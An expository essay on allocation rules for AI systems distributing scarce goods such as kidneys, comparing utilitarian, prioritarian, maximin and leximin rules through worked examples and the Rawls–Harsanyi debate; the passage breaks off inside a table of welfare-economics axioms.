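# Should AI systems that allocate scarce resources maximise the position of the worst-off?

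## The rules compared and a worked example

An allocator decides who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone who could use it. It may be a committee, a single official or, increasingly, software. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) describes how kidney exchange programmes such as the National Kidney Registry in the United States use matching algorithms to choose which patients can swap incompatible donors. Public employment agencies have experimented with allocating support to jobseekers according to their predicted risk of unemployment. Such systems could maximise the position of the worst-off person, an aim that goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls. Utilitarians would instead maximise the total benefit, and prioritarians would maximise a total in which benefits to worse-off people count for more.

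Better prediction does not settle which allocation rule to use. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) splits automated allocation into a prediction task and a decision task. In the prediction task, a model estimates something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in six months. The decision task is to determine who gets how much, given that estimate. Even a perfect forecast of unemployment would leave open whether the last training place should go to the jobseeker with the worst prospects or the one whose prospects it would improve most.

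Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe the allocation decision in a way that covers all the rules compared here. The allocator chooses from a set of feasible allocations, each of which gives every person a level of welfare, measured by a number such as remaining life-years, consumption or a vulnerability score. The rules differ only in their social welfare function, which turns these levels into a single score for each allocation. The allocator picks the allocation with the highest score.

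### The four rules

The utilitarian rule selects the allocation with the highest sum of individual welfare levels. The maximin rule selects the allocation whose lowest welfare level is highest. Ties are common under maximin because only the lowest level counts. The leximin rule breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The prioritarian rule also adds, but it first passes each level through a function that rises ever more slowly, so that a gain of a given size adds more to the score when it goes to somebody lower down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out, this makes prioritarianism a family of rules, one for each choice of function. The usual choice bears the name of the economist Anthony Atkinson:

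score = sum of w^(1−e) / (1−e), or the sum of log w when e = 1

The parameter e measures inequality aversion. One more unit of welfare for a person at level w adds roughly w^(−e) to the score. At e = 1, a year for somebody with one year left counts six times as much as a year for somebody with six years left. At e = 2, it counts 36 times as much. At e = 0, all years count the same and the formula is the utilitarian rule. These ratios make sense only if the welfare measure has a true zero, a requirement that Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list among the choices a prioritarian has to make. Engineers call the same formula alpha fairness and use the case e = 1, "proportional fairness", to share capacity in telecommunications networks.

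As e grows without limit, the worst-off person comes to outweigh everyone else combined. The limiting rule is, more precisely, leximin, though Chen and Hooker and the survey *Operational Research* (2023) give it as maximin. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a paper on spreading information fairly through social networks, proves that the highest-scoring allocation is the leximin one once e exceeds some finite value, which depends on the case.

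### Two kidneys, three patients

Suppose two kidneys are available for three patients. Patient A has 1 year to live without a transplant and 3 with one. Patient B has 4 years without and 14 with, and patient C has 6 without and 20 with. If the allocator uses both kidneys, it can give them to A and B, A and C, or B and C.

| Kidneys go to | Years for A, B, C | Lowest | Total | Score at e = 1 | Score at e = 2 |
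|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 14, 6 | 3 | 23 | 5.53 | −0.57 |
| A and C | 3, 4, 20 | 3 | 27 | 5.48 | −0.63 |
| B and C | 1, 14, 20 | 1 | 35 | 5.63 | −1.12 |

The utilitarian rule gives the kidneys to B and C, for a total of 35 years. Maximin rules that option out because it leaves A with one year. The other two options tie under maximin, since the lowest level in both is 3 years. Leximin breaks the tie on the second-lowest level, which is 6 years if B gets the other kidney and 4 years if C does. It therefore picks A and B, the option with the smallest total of the three.

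The prioritarian answer depends on e. At e = 1 the value function is logarithmic, so the kidneys go to the patients with the largest proportional gains. A transplant multiplies B's remaining years by 3.5, C's by 3.33 and A's by 3, so B and C get the kidneys, as under the utilitarian rule. At e = 2 they go to A and B. B gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between moving A from 1 year to 3 and moving C from 6 to 20. These gains count equally when 1 − 3^(1−e) = 6^(1−e) − 20^(1−e). Apart from e = 1, where both sides are zero, the solution is just under e = 1.05. A prioritarian at 1.04 would therefore give the second kidney to C and one at 1.06 would give it to A, though the two would barely disagree in the abstract.

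By one yardstick, 1.05 is very little inequality aversion. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, a study of health in England, compares e = 1 with e = 10 and cites survey work by Robson and colleagues that puts the English public nearer to 10. At e = 10, a health gain for the most deprived group counts between 4.79 and 21.69 times as much as the same gain for the best-off group, depending on the health measure. But these are large groups whose average health levels are fairly close together. If we apply e = 10 to the three patients, a year at A's starting point counts 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million, times as much as a year at C's, which is practically the same as leximin. A value of e that people endorse for one welfare measure can therefore be very unsuitable for another.

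What leximin costs in this example is 12 of the 35 years that the allocator could have produced. The price of fairness expresses such a loss as a share of the largest attainable total:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair allocation) / largest total

Here that is 12/35, or 34%. If the maximin tie had gone to A and C, it would have been 8/35, or 23%, so an allocator that programs plain maximin and lets the solver break ties can get either figure. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) pairs this measure with the price of efficiency, which is the share of the best attainable minimum that the worst-off person loses when the allocator pursues some other objective. For the utilitarian allocation this is (3 − 1)/3, or 67%, and all of it falls on A. Both measures depend on the problem as well as the rule. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation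 with Random Utilities* (2026) cites a construction for certain large random problems in which a maximin allocation comes close to the largest possible total, so the first measure is near zero. It is high for the three patients because the worst-off one happens to gain least.

Some allocators may want to protect the worst-off only up to a point. Chen and Hooker describe a rule of this kind, proposed by Hooker and Williams in 2012, that counts each person at their own level or at the lowest level plus a margin Δ, whichever is higher. Raising the lowest level therefore raises the count for everyone within the margin, which gives the worst-off extra weight. With Δ = 10, the counts sum to 40 for A and B, 46 for A and C, and 45 for B and C. The rule therefore selects A and C, which none of the other rules singles out. Patient B is left with 4 years, which is within the margin of A's 3, so B's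 own level doesn't affect the total. Chen and Hooker see this as a weakness and address it by replacing the rule's maximin part with leximin.

### When each person gets all or nothing

Many allocation systems use a welfare measure with only two values, the same two for everyone, instead of recording years gained. For example, a family either gets a flat or does not. Suppose those who receive the good end up at 10, those who miss it stay at 1, and at least one person must miss it.

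The lowest level is then 1 whatever the allocator does, so maximin ranks all allocations as equally good, including leaving every unit in the warehouse. Leximin sorts the levels in each allocation from lowest to highest and compares the lists at the first place where they differ. Each list here is a run of ones followed by a run of tens, so the list with fewer ones ranks higher, and leximin serves as many people as possible. The utilitarian rule does the same, since each person served adds 9 to the total. So does any prioritarian rule, because for any value of e, each person served adds the same positive amount to the score.

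Leximin's agreement with the utilitarian rule depends on each person taking at most one unit. If two people both value each of four items at 1, the total is 4 whether one person gets all four or each gets two. The utilitarian rule ranks these allocations equally, while leximin chooses the even split. For this wider setting, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2020) proves that leximin coincides with maximum Nash welfare, which first maximises the number of people who get anything and then the product of what they get. A 2026 paper with the same main title extends the result to prioritarian rules.

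### Equal chances and equal outcomes

When a good is all or nothing, an allocator can still apply maximin to people's chances of getting it, because a chance can take any value between zero and one. Chang and colleagues show this with four patient-donor pairs in a kidney exchange, each consisting of a patient and a willing donor whose kidney does not suit that patient. The second pair can either swap with the first or join a three-way swap with the third and fourth, but not both. Either plan leaves at least one patient without a kidney, so the two tie under maximin without a lottery. If the allocator chooses the three-way swap with probability x and the two-way swap otherwise, the four pairs have chances of 1 − x, 1, x and x, respectively. The smallest of these is largest at x = 1/2, when every pair has at least a one-half chance.

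If the three-way swap is chosen with probability x, the expected number of transplants is 2 + x. The fair coin therefore yields 2.5, while always choosing the three-way swap would yield 3, so the loss, or price of fairness, is one sixth. Maximising the product of the patients' chances gives a compromise at x = 2/3. Programmes that allow only two-way swaps avoid this loss, because every patient with a possible partner belongs to some plan of the largest possible size, and the lottery can be limited to those plans. Chang and colleagues prove that when three-way swaps are also allowed, any patient who could take part in a swap can be included in a plan that serves at most three fewer people than the largest one.

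A lottery can give patients an equal chance of a kidney, but it still leaves somebody without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between equal chances and equal outcomes with two policies. Under the first, a coin flip decides whether Carlie ends up at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Under the second, both end up at 50 for certain. Each person's expected outcome is 50 under both policies, so applying maximin to expectations (the *ex ante* reading) ranks the policies equally. Applying it to final outcomes (the *ex post* reading) ranks the certain 50 higher, because the coin flip always leaves somebody at 20.

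If the certain payment drops to 49, the two readings conflict. Carlie and Dave both now expect more from the coin, but the certain payment leaves the worst-off person with more however the coin lands. Prioritarians face the same difficulty. At e = 1, two people at 41 score higher than one at 80 and one at 20, so a prioritarian who judges by outcomes would turn down a gamble that raises both people's expected welfare by 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that no prioritarian way of ranking gambles can both always favour what is better in expectation for everyone and always favour the option with the better outcome in every eventuality.

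For the three patients the choice of reading changes who gets a kidney:

| What the allocator applies leximin to | Chance of a kidney for A, B, C | Expected years for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Final years | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 14, 6 |
| Expected years | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 3, 10.67, 10.67 |
| Chance of a transplant | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2.33, 10.67, 15.33 |

Patient A does worst in the last row. A system that equalises the chance of a transplant, the quantity used in the kidney-exchange lotteries, treats all three patients alike, so the sickest loses the extra protection that leximin on years would give. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one thinks the patients have equal claims to a kidney or unequal claims to more life.

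### Need, gain and level

People who say that a scarce good should go to the worst-off often mean a different rule from maximin. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* explains that in transplant medicine, favouring the worst-off means first treating the patients most likely to die if left untreated. This greatest-need rule ranks people by their level *without* the good. The greatest-gain rule ranks them by the difference the good would make. Maximin instead compares the levels that everyone would have after the allocation.

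In the kidney example, the greatest-need rule serves A and B, like leximin, and the greatest-gain rule serves B and C, like the utilitarian rule. Leximin and greatest need always select the same people if each person can use one unit, everyone gains something from it, and no two people start at the same level. Passing over a needier person for a less needy one leaves a low number in the sorted list that the allocator could have removed, and leximin ranks that outcome lower.

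The rules give different answers when the neediest person gains nothing. Suppose A would live 1 year with or without a transplant. The greatest-need rule still gives A a kidney, which is wasted. Maximin ranks all three options equally, since the lowest level is 1 year in each, and leximin gives the kidneys to B and C. But if the transplant would give A a single extra day, leximin gives them to A and B, and C loses 14 years so that A can gain that day. Leximin therefore denies A a kidney only when A would gain nothing at all. I think this is the rule's most uncomfortable feature for an automated system, because a rounding error in a survival forecast could decide between no gain and a gain of one day.

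Official rules tend to qualify the greatest-need rule for this reason. The Swedish triage guideline quoted in *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, puts the most seriously ill first, but adds that nobody needs an intervention that does not improve health or quality of life. This excludes interventions that bring no gain, but still puts the most seriously ill first when they would gain only a little. Other policies weigh need and gain together. According to *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom accept a higher cost per unit of health gained when the illness is more severe. That is closer to a prioritarian rule than to maximin, because a large enough gain for a less severe condition can still take priority.

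Part of the disagreement is over what "need" means. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, lists five meanings used in health care, some based on how ill a person is and others on how much treatment would help, and argues that a reasonable concept must combine the two. In his example, Anna has a spinal injury that treatment would cure completely, with a health shortfall of 20 and a possible gain of 20. Ben has severe schizophrenia, with a shortfall of 50 and a possible gain of 5. The greatest-need rule as defined here favours Ben, and the greatest-gain rule favours Anna. Maximin also favours Ben, since treating him cuts the largest remaining shortfall from 50 to 45. A formula that counts each unit of gain twice as heavily as each unit of shortfall would give both patients a score of 60. Herlitz doubts that any such formula is right, because if Anna and Ben really tied,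 a third patient with Anna's injury and a bruised shoulder would have to rank ahead of Ben, which seems absurd. Software still has to produce a ranking, and a difference as small as the bruise will determine it unless someone designs the software to prevent that.

### The worst-off person and the worst-off group

The survey *Operational Research* describes maximin as maximising the welfare of the worst-off "individual or social class", but applying the rule to individuals can lead to the opposite recommendation from applying it to classes. Suppose patients A and C live in the north of a country and B in the south. Without transplants, the average is 3.5 years in the north and 4 in the south, so the north is the worst-off group.

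| Kidneys go to | Northern average (A, C) | Southern average (B) | Lower average | Lowest individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.5 | 14 | 4.5 | 3 |
| A and C | 11.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B and C | 10.5 | 14 | 10.5 | 1 |

Maximin over groups selects B and C, the same allocation as utilitarianism. This leaves A, who is the worst-off individual and belongs to the worst-off group, with a single year. A group's average rises most when the resource goes to the members who gain most from it, and those members are not necessarily badly off.

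Using groups also requires decisions that the individual version avoids, including which groups to protect and whether their size matters. Chen and Hooker object that there is no clear principle for choosing which groups deserve protection, beyond those named in law. Plain maximin gives a group of ten people the same claim as a group of ten thousand, whereas the formula in *Fair Influence Maximization* multiplies each group's term by the number of its members. However, an allocator may know a group's average far better than it knows any one person's prospects, and a single extreme forecast, right or wrong, can determine the individual minimum. Averaging makes the minimum more stable but hides people like A.

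## The philosophical case for and against maximin

In the kidney example, protecting the worst-off patient loses about a third of the life-years the allocator could have produced. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes the best-known argument for accepting such a loss, although it is about the institutions of a whole society.

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if they had to choose without knowing who they would be. Behind this veil of ignorance, they know general facts about society and psychology, but not their own class, sex, talents or idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they compare a fixed list of conceptions of justice two at a time. Each wants a good share of the things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Because nobody can tailor the principles to their own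 advantage, Rawls regards what they would choose as fair. His claim is about what it would be rational to choose, though experiments have since tested what people do choose behind a veil.

"Maximin" is also the name of a rule for individual decisions under uncertainty: compare the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls agreed that this is a bad rule for most decisions. He thought it reasonable under three conditions:

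1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate how likely each outcome is.
2. The chooser cares little about getting more than the best guaranteed minimum, because that minimum is already quite satisfactory.
3. The other options have worst outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls argues that all three conditions hold behind the veil when the alternative is utilitarianism. The veil hides the probabilities. The least advantaged people in a society run on his principles would still have equal liberties and a decent share of resources. A utilitarian society might restrict a small minority's religious freedom if the majority gained enough from it. He concludes that it is rational to judge each principle by the worst position it allows, and that his principles do better on that test. He adds that the conditions need not all hold in full. If the alternatives are truly intolerable, it is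 enough that the minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the probabilities are at least partly unreliable.

### The three conditions when the statistics are good

A transplant service records how many patients of each kind there are and how long they survive. People choosing its allocation rule without knowing which patient they would be could use those records to work out the odds of each position. Rawls's first condition for maximin, that the choosers cannot reliably estimate those odds, then fails unless we hide the records as well. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that whether to admit probabilities behind the veil of ignorance is a moral question rather than a technical one, because each version of the veil represents a different moral ideal. Rawls can therefore keep the condition only by stipulating it, and anyone who applies his argument to a transplant service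 needs a moral reason for ignoring the records. Genuine ignorance is more plausible in the first weeks of a new epidemic, when nobody has survival data.

The second condition fails more clearly. The best guaranteed minimum in the kidney example is 3 years of life, while other positions offer 14 or 20. Hardly anyone would be satisfied with 3 years and indifferent to the chance of more. The condition typically fails in rationing, because allocation rules are needed mainly when there isn't enough to bring everyone to a satisfactory level.

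As for the third condition, dying within a year is plausibly intolerable, but so is dying within three. When each person gets all or nothing, every rule leaves somebody without, so maximin cannot rule out the outcome the chooser fears.

The conditions fit better when an allocator can divide a good that people need only up to a certain amount. Suppose a relief agency has 120 food rations for 100 people. One ration keeps a person from starving, and a second only adds comfort. Guaranteeing everybody one ration provides a tolerable minimum, and any plan that leaves someone with nothing is unacceptable, even if each person's odds of being left out are low and well known. But a utilitarian would distribute the first 100 rations the same way, because preventing starvation adds far more to the total than comfort does. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist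 John Harsanyi argues more generally that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

### What the difference principle covers

Even for a whole society, the argument from the three conditions supports less than people often suppose. Rawls came to use it mainly to defend equal basic liberties. He said that it gives little support to the difference principle, his principle for distributing income and wealth, and that failing to explain this had been a serious fault of his book. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and set out to defend the first without relying on the second.

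The difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. It applies only once institutions secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It also differs from the maximin rule as defined here in what it measures and whose level it counts.

Rawls applies maximin to people's expectations of "social primary goods" over a complete life. His list of these goods includes rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect, but not happiness or health. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, illustrates the difficulty with a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. An index of income would rate this person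 as equally well off as someone with the same income who doesn't have haemophilia. Adding health to the list would correct this, but someone would then have to decide how much health is worth how much income.

Rawls judges each arrangement by the level of a representative member of the least advantaged group, which in the simplest version is the income class with the lowest expectations. He defines this group by its level under each arrangement and not by region, race or sex, so it is unlike the northern patients in the earlier example. A patient with a terrible prognosis may well be rich and therefore outside this group.

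Rawls's main argument for the difference principle in his later work appeals to reciprocity. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) examines a version that starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Paying some people more can then increase what everyone produces together. On this view, the higher pay is fair as long as it also raises the prospects of those who have least, and unfair once the better-off gain at their expense.

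This argument concerns people who produce something together, and it applies poorly to a deceased donor's kidney, which the patients on the waiting list did nothing to produce. It is also impossible to divide two kidneys equally among three patients, except by giving each patient an equal chance of receiving one. Kidney exchange is closer to the case Rawls had in mind, because every pair contributes a donor and the pairs can achieve more transplants together than separately. A pair that makes a longer chain of swaps possible could reasonably ask what it gets in return.

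### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi keeps the veil of ignorance and replaces the decision rule. He imagines someone who has an equal chance of being any member of society and who maximises expected utility. With n people whose utilities are u₁ to uₙ:

expected utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is average utility. When the number of people is fixed, the allocation with the highest average also has the highest total, so the chooser follows the utilitarian rule. (Harsanyi's 1955 theorem reaches a sum of utilities from axioms instead.) If we treat years as utility, the average in the kidney example is 11.7 when B and C receive the kidneys and 7.7 when A and B do.

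Rawls accepted that equal probabilities are reasonable if the people behind the veil use probabilities at all, but he rejected using probabilities that have no basis in fact. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job however safe the plane is. We can calculate how pessimistic a chooser would have to be in the kidney example. If being B and being C are equally likely, someone who values every year equally would prefer the kidneys to go to A and B only if the chance of being A were above 78%.

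Most people, however, do not value each additional year equally. Someone might regard four certain years as just as good as a coin flip between two and eight. This implies a logarithmic utility function, and applying Harsanyi's method to it gives the same ranking as the Atkinson formula at e = 1. Arrow allows for more cautious choosers with utilities of the form −U^(−a), where a larger a means greater aversion to risk. This matches the Atkinson formula with e = a + 1, so it approaches maximin only as a grows without limit. In the kidney example, though, someone only slightly more cautious than the person indifferent to the coin flip would choose the option that leximin ranks highest.

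An allocator could therefore follow Harsanyi exactly and still give a lot of extra weight to patients with few years left. It could not justify maximin this way, because that would require unlimited aversion to risk, which Harsanyi remarks would prevent a person from ever crossing a street.

Harsanyi's best-known counterexample to the difference principle involves a doctor who has two patients critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer, and the antibiotic would prolong that patient's life by several months. He argues that under the difference principle the doctor should give the drug to the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two, while according to utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the patient who would return to normal health.

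Whether maximin has this implication depends on the welfare measure. Suppose the untreated patient dies at once, and treatment would give the healthy patient 40 years and the cancer patient half a year. If welfare is measured in remaining years, the lowest level is zero whichever patient the doctor treats, so maximin ranks the two choices equally. Leximin favours treating the healthy patient because 40 years is more than half a year. To get Harsanyi's result, the measure must place the cancer patient lower even when both go untreated, perhaps by counting the suffering the cancer has already caused. A designer who moves from remaining years to a broader measure of how badly life has gone could therefore reverse the decision without changing the rule. Harsanyi's underlying objection doesn't depend on this detail, though, because leximin on remaining years would still take 14 years from patient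 C to give patient A one more day.

Rawls defends giving priority to the worst-off by appealing to Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. He argues that letting one person go without because somebody else would benefit more treats the first person as a means. Harsanyi finds this strained, since the allocator only denies that person something nobody had a prior claim to. He adds that if this did count as using someone, it would be worse to deny a patient a large benefit so that another could have a trivial one. I find this reply convincing for organs and hospital beds, where every possible allocation disappoints somebody.

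Both critics grant maximin one practical advantage. A maximin allocator needs to know only who is worse off than whom, while a utilitarian allocator also needs to know how much each person would gain. Harsanyi therefore accepts maximin as an approximation in problems such as setting income tax. If a study based on maximin recommended a top rate of 50%, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was no higher, and probably a little lower.

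### Is an AI allocator small-scale?

Rawls answered the pneumonia example in his 1974 paper by saying that maximin does not apply to small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. He called it "a macro not a micro principle", a phrase Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He replaced the two patients with a national policy on whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, which could affect several hundred thousand people. He also asked what number of people could possibly mark the boundary between one set of moral principles and another.

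The second objection assumes that "scale" means the number of people affected. In Rawls's later work, how the principles of justice apply depends on the kind of institution, so there is no critical number to find. The principles apply first to the "basic structure", meaning the way a society's main institutions fit together and shape people's prospects. They limit what associations within society may do but do not fully determine their internal rules. Harsanyi's first objection remains, because a national policy on medical care looks much more like part of the basic structure than a doctor's choice does.

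Rawls took the term "local justice", which he used for the rules of particular institutions, from the political theorist Jon Elster. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) applies Elster's account to software. Das observes that computer scientists usually take their objectives from economics, whereas institutions that ration goods have long used principles that match none of the standard welfare functions. Three of these principles concern welfare. They favour those in greatest need, those who would gain most, and those who will end up best off, as when a selective school admits the most gifted pupils even if it adds little to what they would have achieved anyway. Institutions also use waiting time, lotteries and personal status.

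Das argues that no single principle is best in every setting. Transplant systems commonly favour sicker patients, even though transplanting healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that the alternative would create a feeling that society could abandon anyone, which people regard as harmful to social cohesion. This reason for putting the sickest first is unrelated to Rawls's veil of ignorance, and a utilitarian could accept it too.

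In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, argues instead that AI is now part of the basic structure, because it influences who gets bail, welfare, public housing and loans. He gives two reasons for applying principles of distributive justice to it. First, some institutions have to counteract the large inequalities that build up from many separate transactions, and algorithms increasingly do this. Second, the systems have a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances.

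The two positions are compatible if we consider decisions case by case. A national rule for allocating organs applies to everyone in the country whose organs fail. Patients can rarely go elsewhere, and the rule settles years in advance which kinds of patient will tend to live, so it easily meets Gabriel's second test. When a single ward decides who gets its last bed tonight, staff can examine the particular patients, and another hospital may have room. Rawls set aside this sort of case, and Das's local principles seem better suited to it.

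Software can turn small-scale decisions into large-scale ones. If several hundred wards buy the same triage program, each makes only its own decisions, but a patient turned away by one ward may get the same score at all the others. Das warns that a series of locally just decisions can add up to a serious problem for one group. Whether an AI allocator is small-scale therefore depends less on the size of each decision than on how widely the same rule is used and whether people can avoid it.

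Philosophers also disagree about what belongs to the basic structure. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes one camp that includes only legally coercive institutions and another that includes any institution with profound effects on people's lives. She applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. That seems too broad, since it would cover a tennis club that uses AI to assign courts.

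Even a system that clearly belongs to the basic structure need not have maximin as its objective. The difference principle requires society's institutions, taken together, to serve its least advantaged members, and an organ rule could serve them without ranking patients by need. Suppose patient A is wealthy, while B and C belong to the lowest income class. An allocator designed to help that class would give the kidneys to B and C, as the utilitarian rule does.

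Gabriel's argument more directly implies that the operator must be able to justify the system in public. Private goals are not enough, and developers should test the system before using it and explain its performance in non-technical language. This requirement favours maximin a little, because an official can explain "we help the worst-off first" in a sentence but would struggle to explain why the country's inequality-aversion parameter is 1.06 and not 1.04.

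### The patient who can barely be helped

Arrow raised a difficulty that remains even if maximin applies only to large institutions. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin appears to require these procedures, because any gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to others that leaves them no worse off than that person.

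Suppose 1,000 healthy people each have a welfare level of 50 and one patient has a level of 1. A treatment raises the patient's level by one unit for every 10,000 units that the others give up, shared equally among them. The rules then lead to these levels:

| Rule | Each healthy person | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, e = 2 | 50 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, e = 3 | 41.0 | 1.9 |
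| Maximin | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under maximin, society loses nearly nine tenths of its welfare to move one person from 1 to 5.5. A less effective treatment makes the result worse. If raising the patient by one unit took 1,000 units from the healthy, they would give until their own welfare fell to 25.5. If it took 100,000 units, their welfare would fall to 1.5. They would give nothing only if the treatment had no effect.

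Rawls replied that this kind of case would not arise in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that raising the prospects of the better-off also raises those of the worst-off, for instance because higher rewards encourage better performance. Arrow thought this plainly false. A government can cut taxes on high incomes and welfare payments at the same time, which helps the rich and hurts the poor. He added that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian rule would recommend the same policies. Rawls's assumption is even less plausible for scarce goods, since a kidney that goes to C does nothing for A.

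A defender of maximin could instead limit the priority to people below some threshold. Rawls's later work contains a similar principle, which requires society to meet basic needs before it applies the other principles. A threshold limits how much other people can lose, but the loss can still be large. With the threshold at 10, the healthy people in the example could still fall from 50 to 10 to raise the patient from 1 to 5. The allocator could avoid this by giving priority only to people it can lift to the threshold, but then this patient would get nothing.

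Another answer is to cap how much of the attainable total the allocator may sacrifice for the worst-off. With a cap of 1%, each healthy person gives up half a unit and the patient gains a twentieth of a unit. Such a cap is easy to program, but the reason for having one is that the losses of better-off people matter in themselves, which maximin denies. Someone who accepts this has little reason to ignore those losses below 1% and treat them as decisive above it.

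### Priority without absoluteness

The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a more principled way to count everyone's losses in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. His priority view, the idea behind the prioritarian rule, gives the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority. That weight depends on how well off a person is, not on comparison with others. Parfit gave the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would do so even if nobody lived lower down. On this view, there is therefore nothing good about levelling down, which means making some people worse off without helping anyone.

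As the table shows, the prioritarian rule's protection against extreme sacrifices depends on e. At e = 2 the patient gets nothing, while at e = 3 the healthy together give up more than 9,000 units for a gain of less than one. An allocator that adopts the priority view still faces Arrow's objection until someone chooses a value of e and works out what it implies for the cases that require the largest sacrifices.

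Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009) that the view gives the wrong answer when only one person is involved. Their example is a person who has an equal chance of developing a slight or a very severe disability and must choose a treatment before knowing which. One treatment helps only if the disability is slight, the other only if it is very severe. As an illustration, the first might raise the person's utility from 80 to 90 and the second from 20 to 30. The gains are equal, so the person is indifferent between the treatments.

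Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing on that person's behalf could reasonably be indifferent too. But they think that if half of a group were certain to develop the slight disability and the other half the very severe one, the stranger should help the second half, because different people would have competing claims. The priority view cannot account for this difference. At e = 1, it values the gain from 20 to 30 at about 3.4 times the gain from 80 to 90 in both situations.

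A prioritarian can reply that a benefit matters more if it reaches someone in a terrible condition, regardless of who else is involved. But that means choosing a treatment by a standard that the patient does not share. The objection matters most for systems that recommend treatments to individual patients. Systems that only choose between patients face competing claims, and in those cases Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse-off.

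Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, finds a position between Harsanyi and Rawls by changing the theory of rational choice. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption that we have an equal chance of being anyone, but argues that a rational person may care more about what happens in the worse outcomes than expected utility allows. A "risk function" r(p) sets how much weight a person gives to a benefit that has probability p. To score a distribution, we start with the lowest level of utility, which everyone is sure to reach, and add each step up multiplied by r of the chance of reaching it. The score is Harsanyi's average if r(p) = p, and the rule becomes maximin if uncertain benefits get no weight.

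Buchak's example uses r(p) = p². Policy X leaves 20% of people at a utility of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while Policy Y gives everyone 4. The average under X is 4.01, so a utilitarian just prefers it. With the risk function, the chances of getting beyond each level are 80%, 30% and 1%, which gives:

score of X = 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

Policy Y still scores 4 and now clearly ranks first. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should lean towards caution within reasonable limits. This leads to a rule that gives more weight to the relatively worse-off and some weight to everyone.

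For the three kidney patients, the same function gives a score of 7.4 if B and C receive the kidneys and 5.2 for each of the other options. It therefore selects B and C, as the utilitarian rule does, and would select A and B only if the exponent rose from 2 to about 3.9. In the example with 1,000 healthy people, the patient would count about twice as much as the average person, far too little to justify the treatment. A rule of this kind therefore avoids Arrow's objection without a threshold or a cap.

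The drawback is that the weight depends only on a person's rank. If everyone else is at 50, Buchak's function gives the worst-off person the same weight at 49 as at 1, whereas on Parfit's view that person has a much stronger claim to help at 1.

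## What the axioms of welfare economics show

Arguing from examples such as Harsanyi's pneumonia patients and Arrow's barely treatable patient tends to leave each side with its own preferred case. Welfare economists instead state general requirements for ranking allocations, known as axioms, and prove which rules meet all of them. Anyone who accepts the axioms in such a theorem must accept the rule. But if the rule has a consequence that nobody can accept, at least one axiom must be wrong, and there are only a few to examine.

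### Five axioms

In this table, (3, 8) stands for an allocation that leaves one person at a welfare level of 3 and another at 8. "Yes" means the rule satisfies the axiom in every case.

| Axiom | Two-person case | Utilitarian | Prioritarian | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | (3, 8) and (8, 3) are equally good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
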